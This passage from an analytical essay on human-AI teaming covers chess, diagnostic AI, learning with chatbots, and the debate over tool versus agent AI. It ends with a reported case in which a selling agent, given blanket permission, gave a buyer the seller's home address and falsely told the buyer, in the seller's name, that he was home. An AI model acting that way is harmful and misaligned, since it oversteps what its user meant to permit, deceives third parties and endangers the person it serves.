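A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess.com was more informative, because people and computers could enter in any combination. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest machines. According to Kasparov, the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He thought that computers had become too strong for people playing alone by about 2004, so the teams were better than either partner alone. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. They beat grandmasters, some of whom had better hardware, and Kasparov credited their method of making the computers look very deeply into positions. The tournament is good evidence that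 people could still improve on the best machines, though a single event is weak evidence for a general rule about method.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use chess programs, or engines, so most serious games are now contests between human-machine teams. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes what a person used to contribute. In one of Edwards's games, a published guide recommended castling, and engines did too because it kept White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn would be useless, since Black could block its path. He found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a bishop move that people and engines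 had missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

So people still added something more than a decade after they could no longer compete alone. Edwards thinks that engines based on neural networks have nearly ended this. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with a score of plus 12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with plus 2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. His remaining hope was to manoeuvre slowly towards a goal too far ahead for the engine to calculate. He tried this in the final and spent dozens of moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. But the rest of the plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He chose another plan, and the game was still drawn.

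The 34th final began in December 2024. By late August 2026, players had finished 54 per cent of the games, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). The unfinished games may include some wins, since people probably play on longest when they still hope to win. Contributors to Uski's online forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* mention an experimental tournament in which players start from set openings, because otherwise the games "would all be draws".

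Draws alone don't prove that chess players who use engines add nothing, since two opponents might help their engines equally. However, a player who regularly improved on an engine's ideas should win now and then. Chess probably limits what anyone can add. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as seems likely, a partner can hardly improve on an engine that almost never loses. Most work has no such limit, so chess may be a poor guide to fields where a better answer is nearly always possible.

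### What several hundred experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate comparisons. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that classified or predicted things. To combine scores from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

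Teams of people and AI scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better partner alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone and worse than about 59 per cent of the better partner's results alone. On average, the AI improved the person's work, but using only the better partner would have produced better results.

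The effect of combining people with AI depended on the type of task. There was a loss of 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and a gain of 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the comparisons involved creating something, too few to rule out a true gain of zero for those tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has both inspired and routine parts, which a person and an AI can divide between them. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

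Which partner was better alone mattered even more. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better.

These results predate the spread of today's AI, so the same researchers looked again. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI and share almost no studies with the earlier work. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35.

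The gain over people may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. The loss against the better partner is based on far less evidence, since only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than current ones.

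The newer analysis found greater augmentation and synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the gain in those was too uncertain to be strong evidence. The newer result is a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways, but it fits the earlier explanation of why creative work went better.

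### Who overrides whom

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision. The person could affect the result only by deciding when to accept the suggestion.

One group of experimenters tested people on several tasks, using the same set-up and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

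A short calculation shows why the same person can help one machine and harm another. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right. Suppose that the person repairs a share *r* of its errors but also overrules and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers. The team is then right in a share of cases equal to

*a* + *r*(1 − *a*) − *wa*.

The table shows the results for 1,000 cases when the person corrects half of the machine's errors and changes 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

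| Machine alone | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 right | 150 | 35 | 815 right |
| 900 right | 50 | 45 | 905 right |
| 960 right | 20 | 48 | 932 right |
| 980 right | 10 | 49 | 941 right |

The person checks equally well in every row, but a more accurate machine leaves her fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that she could wrongly change. Her checking stops helping when the machine's accuracy passes *r*/(*r* + *w*), which is about 91 per cent here.

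In practice, *r* and *w* would change too. A better machine's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would make her even less useful. If she learned to trust the machine, she would spoil fewer correct answers but also repair fewer errors, and if she never overruled it, she would have no effect on its results. Someone who is worse than the machine on average can still improve its results if she is reliably better at one kind of case and can recognise such cases.

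Programming offers some of these cases. METR's trials compared programmers with and without AI, so they measured augmentation and cannot show what the programmers added. Sumner's rewrite of Bun is more suggestive, because he caught his agents writing empty functions and corrected their instructions. He could do this without writing better Rust than the agents. Nobody ran the rewrite without him for comparison, but it is hard to believe the result would have been as good.

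### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Whether to remove the person is now debated most openly in medicine. The American Medical Association prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence", and Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that in its new framework the association insists on a central role for doctors. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the technology investor Vinod Khosla make the opposite case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), published in the medical journal JAMA. Medical Economics quotes their claim that using people to correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready for autonomous work in some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

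In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* between physicians and its system MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the system's score as 83.2 per cent on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3 per cent against 46.8 per cent.

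UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* adds that the physicians worked individually, with reference materials. The specialists and medical teams who would normally handle such difficult cases took no part. Neither account gives a result for physicians working with the system, so the figures can't show whether a physician would have improved on it. By the calculation above, a physician who wrongly changed 5 per cent of the system's correct diagnoses on the difficult cases would have to correct about a quarter of its errors to match its accuracy. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston, but it will again compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions.

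An earlier paper in Science used the records of real emergency patients. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* reports that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and two doctors each made diagnoses from the information available on arrival, and again when the patient was ready for admission. The model did better both times, but one doctor nearly caught up when more information was available.

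The table lists these results alongside three comparisons that did include a team. Figures are percentages. The vignettes are written case descriptions from a 2024 trial.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Diagnostic vignettes | 74 | About 90 | 76 |
| Emergency patients on arrival | 50 and 55 | 67 | None reported |
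| Emergency patients at admission | 70 and 79 | 81 | None reported |
| Difficult cases (Microsoft) | 36 | 83 | None reported |
| Emergency cases (Microsoft) | 47 | 80 | None reported |

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial with the vignettes, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Their median score was only two percentage points higher than that of the other half, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

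Not every trial has gone this way. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* contrasts this trial with a study by McDuff and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with ordinary searches. That result shows augmentation, but physicians can gain a lot from a model and still do worse than it does alone.

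Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely most on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. They describe it in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, which he published in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own, which turned out worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because the AI had to gather its own information. But the physicians didn't necessarily read the AI's recommendations, so some of the visits may have tested a physician alone.

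### What the person knows and the machine doesn't

Tests on written cases are partly unfair to doctors, because the doctor and the machine read the same text and the doctor can't add any information about the patient. In a clinic, a doctor might notice that a patient who reports feeling fine is out of breath after crossing the room. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most studies in which language models match or outperform clinicians use simulated or structured cases, and that such studies do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

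Wachter argued that patients don't know which details matter, so a physician has to draw those details out. He cited an Oxford study in which AI systems diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case than when given a clinical description. Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that a patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache". They argued that a real patient would not have made that mistake.

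They have a point about the design, though real patients also leave things out. The example shows that a person can also weaken a team by passing on information badly, without overruling the machine. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a test with actors as patients, in which expert physicians judged how well Google's system AMIE and human doctors took a history. The experts rated AMIE favourably 97 per cent of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50 per cent for the doctors, and 68 per cent of the time for asking about medications, against 45 per cent.

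If machines become better at asking questions, the doctor's private knowledge will be worth less, because the machine can obtain much of it directly. Some will still be available only to whoever is in the room. It may then work best for the doctor to report what she notices and let the machine weigh it, which reverses the usual roles. In 1993, Vinge asked for something in between. He complained that decision aids were too much like oracles and wanted systems that the user would guide as much as they informed the user.

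Wachter accepts that AI will eventually be able to form an accurate picture of a messy real case. He disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about how much of medicine consists of other work, and whether patients will keep valuing it. A score for correct diagnoses leaves out comforting a frightened patient or persuading someone to take their pills. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that these contributions have to outweigh physicians' errors, and cite estimates of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Settling the disagreement would require measuring patients' health when AI works alone and when physicians work with it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recommends similar tests for medical AI, comparing the machine alone, people alone and people with the machine, and checking patients' outcomes where relevant.

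### From doing the task to choosing it

The winners of the 2005 chess tournament contributed a method of directing their computers. Software such as MAI-DxO, which coordinates models, can now supply some of that direction. UA.News reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, diagnosed 46.4 per cent of the difficult cases by itself and nearly 69 per cent with MAI-DxO. GPT-5 reached 78.9 per cent with a short prompt, and MAI-DxO added only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost of a case by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. Good direction, whether from a person or from software, seems to matter less as the models improve.

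A person can still decide what the machine should work on. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis would not have existed without the researchers, who chose the question, defined synergy, set the rules for including studies and registered the plan in advance. AI agents then searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent using another company's model checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no mistakes in the extracted averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers described their own checks as a sanity check, and nobody measured whether those checks improved the result.

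Mathematics is similar. When a model can find a proof by itself, a mathematician who confirms it gives others a reason to believe it but does not make it more correct. If the model also writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check it. The mathematician may still choose which theorem is worth proving, make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, and work out what follows from the theorem. A test that scored only finished proofs would not measure these contributions.

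In most of the experiments, the experimenter picks the task and the scoring in advance, so a participant who would have asked a better question has no chance to do so. This limitation probably makes people look less useful than they are in ordinary work. But people may not always choose problems better than machines do, since choosing a promising problem is also a skill, and nothing in these experiments suggests that machines can't learn it.

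One could test this by giving equal budgets to a group of researchers, a set of agents, and a mixed group of both, and letting each choose its own projects. A year later, independent experts could compare the results without knowing who produced them. Speed would matter as well as quality, because including people might mean the mixed group finishes far fewer projects than the agents alone. If the mixed group still produced the most valuable work, its people would be adding something that a score on a fixed task can't measure.

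## Whether the assisted person becomes more capable

A navigator's results can improve every year because her software improves, even if she learns nothing. Tim van Gelder, a former academic philosopher who worked on argument-mapping software, drew a related distinction in 2006, after a newspaper used the term "intelligence augmentation" for an online game. Google paired strangers and gave them 90 seconds to label pictures. The players earned points, and Google got descriptions of pictures its computers couldn't recognise. Van Gelder objected that the game made Google's system smarter but left the players much as they were. He suggested calling this "intelligence exploitation" and keeping "augmentation" for tools that make people smarter, even if the tools themselves are stupid.

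His example of a stupid tool was a shovel, which can't dig on its own but helps a person dig far more effectively. Someone who borrows a shovel moves more earth, but is no better at digging after returning it. Other aids improve abilities that people keep when the aid is gone. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* gives the example of the abacus, which people can internalise until they calculate better without it. Finding out which kind of aid a chatbot is requires testing its users without it.

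### Answers and new ideas

In *Thought as a Technology*, Nielsen (2016) hoped that computers could be more like the abacus, with objects and operations that become part of how the user thinks. This interested him more than the common picture of augmentation as "cognitive outsourcing", in which a person sends off a question, such as the distance to the Moon, and gets back an answer. Someone can master Microsoft Word and still write badly, but someone who masters Photoshop has learned a good deal about manipulating images, because the program is built around ideas such as layers.

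*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) describes an AI tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts could draw one from 40. The user picked some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The program averaged the 40 numbers across each group, then subtracted the ordinary average from the bold one. Adding a little of the difference to another font's numbers made that font bolder. The method worked for any quality the user could show by examples, so a designer could start to think in terms of qualities that some fonts have and others lack.

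The network had also learned some principles of type design. Simply thickening a capital A fills in the hole at the top. Professional designers keep the hole open, and the program did this by lowering the crossbar. But a user could get a good bold A without noticing that the bar had moved, let alone understanding why. Carter and Nielsen admitted that such principles stayed implicit in the network, and wanted future interfaces to make them explicit. They did not test whether people who had used the program drew better letters without it.

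They also warned against judging an interface by how easy it is to use at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions to other physicists in 1948, he mystified them, while Julian Schwinger's more conventional algebra was an immediate success. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists came to find the diagrams more powerful.

### Practice, feedback and effort

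People build most skills by practising, making an effort and finding out what they got wrong. An aid can help or hinder all of this. A navigator who plots her position on a chart before looking at the satellite receiver learns at once how far off her plot was, but if she looks at the receiver first, she has little reason to plot.

Hofman's *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* describes a trial in which several hundred pupils in England studied short history passages. Three days later, they remembered and understood the passages they had taken notes on, with or without a chatbot, better than those they had studied with the chatbot alone. Taking notes forces a reader to select and rephrase, whereas a chatbot's explanation can remove difficulties that help people learn. Among the pupils who took notes while using the chatbot, about a quarter simply copied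 its words into their notes.

Many pupils nevertheless found the chatbot more helpful than taking notes. They may have had a point, because the test covered only what was in the passages, and some of them had asked the chatbot about other things, such as Nelson Mandela's life.

### A thousand students in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. Grades on the practice problems were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot, and 127 per cent higher with the version that gave hints, than without AI.

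Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 would have got about 50. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch. Students who had used the hints did about as well as the group without AI, according to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*.

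In that second result, the hints more than doubled practice grades but did not measurably improve what students could do alone, so the practice grades were almost useless as a sign of learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

### What the Stanford review found

Bastani and colleagues tested a model from 2023 in one subject, and later experiments have given mixed results. In a review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found 52 studies that could test cause and effect among the 1,686 papers in their collection. The table shows how much the results vary.

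| Task | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar technical topic, US undergraduates | 211 | AI or ordinary resources | Higher knowledge scores with AI, still visible a week later |
| Preparing a presentation, Brazilian undergraduates | 85 | ChatGPT or ordinary resources | Lower scores with ChatGPT 45 days later |
| School mathematics, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Lessons using AI for eight weeks, or the usual lessons | Scores 0.26 standard deviations higher with AI |
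| School mathematics, United States | 6,997 | Practice with or without an AI tutor | No overall difference on a later test |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Teachers set the objectives and led class discussions, so the study did not test students using a chatbot on their own.

In the Brazilian study, students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing and the others spent 5.8, so the others may have remembered more because they studied longer. Saving 2.6 hours helped students who only needed the presentation, but those who needed to understand the subject missed some of the work that would have taught it to them.

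Walker and colleagues concluded that students tend to learn more from AI if they ask it to explain a subject than if they have it do their assignments, but that neither use helps consistently. In the experiment with 211 undergraduates, those who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mainly had AI draft their essays. However, the students chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

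Evidence from ordinary use points the same way. One study covered 3.2 million answers on a mathematics website used by American schools and colleges. Some problems were easy to paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs and were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when practising unsupervised. When they were later supervised, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. For a student who would have got 80 per cent right, that means getting 75 per cent.

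Giving people hints instead of answers doesn't reliably help them learn more. In an experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who had to work through hints first. The hints that worked in Turkey used guidance from teachers, which may have mattered more than withholding the answer.

The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests. Most of the studies in the collection are preprints, and few followed students for long. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) notes that only ten of the 52 studies took place in American schools. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, told Education Week that asking whether AI is good for learning is like asking whether paper is. Many other summaries are more optimistic but unreliable. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk,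 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College audited 14 meta-analyses that had found benefits, and all of them failed basic standards. One had pooled a study of primary-school sports lessons with a study of simulations for medical students.

### Programmers, essays and colonoscopies

Beginners who learn to program with AI can finish a task without understanding the result. In one of the 2026 experiments from the Stanford review, 24 Canadian undergraduates did a coding task with either ChatGPT or ordinary online resources. ChatGPT helped beginners perform better, but their understanding did not improve to match, especially when ChatGPT had written the whole solution.

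In another study, 22 programmers worked with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner. Copilot improved their work and made it less tiring. When they repeated the tasks alone about a week later, those who had used Copilot did no better than the others, and their performance had dropped more since the first session. With so few people, chance differences between the groups could explain much of either result.

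A much larger trial followed 770 high-school students in Taiwan through a five-month Python programming course. Everyone had the same AI tutor, but the software chose each exercise for some students based on how they were working, while the others followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. This shows that software can raise unaided skill by choosing better practice. The researchers suspected that the first group did better simply because they were more engaged. Since every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether having it was better than having none.

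"Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025) drew far more attention, partly because it recorded brain activity, but it had only 55 participants. They wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Afterwards, 83 per cent of the ChatGPT group (roughly 15 people, if the three groups were about equal) couldn't quote from their own essays, compared with 11 per cent of the others. A difference this large probably isn't chance, but people naturally struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, so it is weak evidence of whether they had become worse at writing or thinking.

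All these people were still learning. Experts might lose a skill they already have, and the best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

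The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, though either would affect patients examined without AI in the same way.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

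On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

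Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for mathematical progress because nobody could do it without new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified. In the statement that Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* carries in Romanian, the signatories apply the same reasoning to education, arguing that people train in a subject partly to become able to ask new questions. A machine that supplies the solution doesn't give them that ability.

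In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes what he learned from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. The theorem implies that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out the gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He found that taking gaps repeatedly eventually gives a constant 24 for fourth powers and 1 × 2 × … × *n* for *n*th powers. He made no progress on the theorem, but he had discovered a piece of mathematics for himself. A chatbot could have told him in seconds that Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier.

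In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He suggests that groups of mathematicians could share the work of understanding an AI's proofs, as they do with the classification.

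Mathematicians may learn a great deal from a proof nobody would otherwise have found. But someone has to be able to follow it, and mathematicians have mostly acquired that ability by working on problems themselves. Nguyen's answer therefore works better for today's mathematicians than for students who might never get that practice, unless the students learn some other way.

### With the tool in hand

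One view is that we should measure people's ability with the tool in hand. If they will have AI for the rest of their lives, testing them without it may be as artificial as taking away Otto's notebook and then asking him for the museum's address. Few people regret losing mental arithmetic to calculators, and Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* argues that writing did not ruin memory and calculators did not destroy mathematics.

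Letting a tool replace a skill is reasonable when the tool is nearly always available and rarely wrong, and when the skill has little other use. Hardly anyone needs to extract square roots on paper. A shopkeeper who uses a calculator makes fewer mistakes and has more time for the shop. If AI assisted at every colonoscopy and doctors found more adenomas with it than they ever had alone, patients would be better off even if the doctors' unaided skill had declined.

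Relying on a tool without having the skill yourself is less reasonable when you have to notice mistakes. If someone wants 48 × 21 but accidentally enters 210 instead of 21, the calculator shows 10,080. A person who can estimate knows the answer should be about 50 × 20, or 1,000, and tries again, while someone who can't will write down 10,080. Calculator users therefore still need some arithmetic. Bastani and colleagues make the same argument about AI, whose mistakes are often much harder to spot than an extra zero. Better models will make fewer mistakes, which weakens the argument, but it will still apply as long as people have to judge whether the machine answered the question they meant to ask.

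The reply also fails when the skill is a step towards learning another. Teachers set Turkish teenagers algebra problems to give them practice, since nobody needs the answers. A student who skips that practice may do well this year with AI but be unable to follow next year's course or know what to ask the AI about it.

A score achieved with a tool can also mostly measure the tool. If a professor and a ten-year-old both get 1,008 from a calculator, the result tells us little about either of them. Giving the same tool to different people would help show how much of an assisted result depends on the person. If two people do a task equally well with the same assistant, the difference in what they know didn't affect the result.

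Some people also want the ability for its own sake. Someone who takes up the piano, for example, wants to play the pieces herself. Carter and Nielsen pointed out that learning to play chess or Go well is worthwhile even if machines play better.

An experiment could test the reply by its own standard, which is how well people perform with AI. Researchers would teach one group a subject with AI and another without it, then give everyone the same assistant and secretly plant errors in some of its answers. If the group that learned without AI caught more of the errors, unaided practice would have made them better at using AI, and even someone who cared only about assisted results would have a reason to keep such practice.

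## Whether assistants stay tools, and whose purposes they serve

Being able to spot an assistant's mistakes helps only someone who sees its work before it takes effect. A program that displays a route lets the navigator check it first, but a program that steers the ship may not. Some people who worried about dangerous AI therefore hoped that developers would build only programs that give advice and leave people to act on it.

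### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that a generally intelligent agent would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build one.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. She can change the settings or ignore the advice. He argued that the program has no reason to trick her, because it isn't trying to maximise anything.

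In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes a passage where Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can turn an agent into a tool by changing one instruction. Karnofsky thought they could do this with most or all modern software. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he said that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work.

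A summary can mislead even if the program that writes it never acts. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or describe a plan in the most attractive way. Users also check less as they come to trust the answers.

Gwern adds that directions are meant to be followed, so even Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it, but the stretches come in opposite orders on the two routes. The drivers split evenly and each takes 65 minutes. An app then shows everyone a short cut that links the two stretches that slow with traffic and takes almost no time itself. The short cut is the fastest choice for each driver, but once all 4,000 take it, each of those stretches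 takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. In this example of Braess's paradox, the app made everyone's journey longer even though it controlled no cars and gave each driver accurate advice.

### Why tools might become agents

Gwern also had economic reasons to expect agents to replace tools. People often want a task done for them, just as most people who ask for directions would prefer to be at their destination already. The human's part of the work also limits how fast the whole system can run, a serious handicap in areas such as high-speed stock trading. Removing the person becomes more tempting as the software improves, even if the system then gets worse in other ways. Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters could delay the shift, but expected the pressure to continue.

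The other reason was performance. A program that can act can also choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to run another program. Similarly, a scientist who can stop an experiment as soon as the answer is clear often needs far less data than one who must follow a fixed plan. Gwern argued that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The argument assumes that the agent has learned when it is better not to act. It is also only about performance, and a more effective program can do more damage when it is wrong.

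In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested building a large collection of AI services instead of one powerful mind. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Some services would develop others, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do anything people might want from a general agent, though none would need aims beyond its task.

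A shipowner could buy forecasts from one service and routes from another, but a person or a program has to decide which service to call next. A person would limit the whole system to her own speed, while a program would be doing much of an agent's job. Drexler did not claim that nobody would build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

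### The agents of 2026

Meta released an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and three weeks later OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots. Both run in the cloud and keep working after the user leaves. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Muse can shop, fill in forms, plan travel, send email and monitor prices, while Dots can do ongoing research and recurring jobs across connected applications. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) calls Muse "goal-first". If a user asks it to find new customers, for example, it makes a plan, works on it, and returns when something changes or it needs approval.

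At first, Dots cost individual users at least $100 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI has since opened them to subscribers who pay $20.

Karnofsky's default picture has therefore not lasted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Gwern more or less expected this. Gwern's argument about performance is harder to judge, because language models learn much from predicting fixed text, which requires no action in the world. Still, a model that can run a program and check the result can correct mistakes it would otherwise pass on to the user.

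Karnofsky's technical point has held up better than his forecast. Muse has separate permissions for reading information and for changing things, and a Dot doing unrequested research can only read until a further action passes a permission check. The same software can therefore work as a tool or as an agent, depending on its settings. Drexler's picture also partly fits, since Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and assign work to other agents, which makes them look like a collection of services with an agent in charge.

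### Selling a camera

Selling an old camera online shows how a user can hand over control through a series of small decisions.

| Stage | What the user decides | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Everything, after seeing typical prices | Looks up recent sales |
| Approval of each action | Whether to send each message | Drafts replies to buyers |
| Approval of a type of action | Which offer to accept | Answers all questions from buyers |
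| Rules | A minimum price of $300 | Negotiates, accepts an offer and arranges collection |
| A goal | To raise $500 by Friday | Chooses what to sell, where and to whom |

Each change is reasonable. If 40 messages arrive and she spends 30 seconds checking each reply, she loses 20 minutes to a sale the agent should have made easier. Most of the buyers only want to know whether the camera is still available. After she has approved 30 replies without changing a word, reading the next one carefully seems pointless, even though it might contain her address.

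Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse* describes a similar case with Muse. A man selling equipment on Facebook's Marketplace chose "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission, though "Allow One Time" was next to it. He thought he would still approve each offer, but he had permitted every future Marketplace reply, including ones that contained the pickup address. Muse gave a buyer the seller's home address, and when the buyer messaged from the door, it replied in the seller's name that he was home when he was out.

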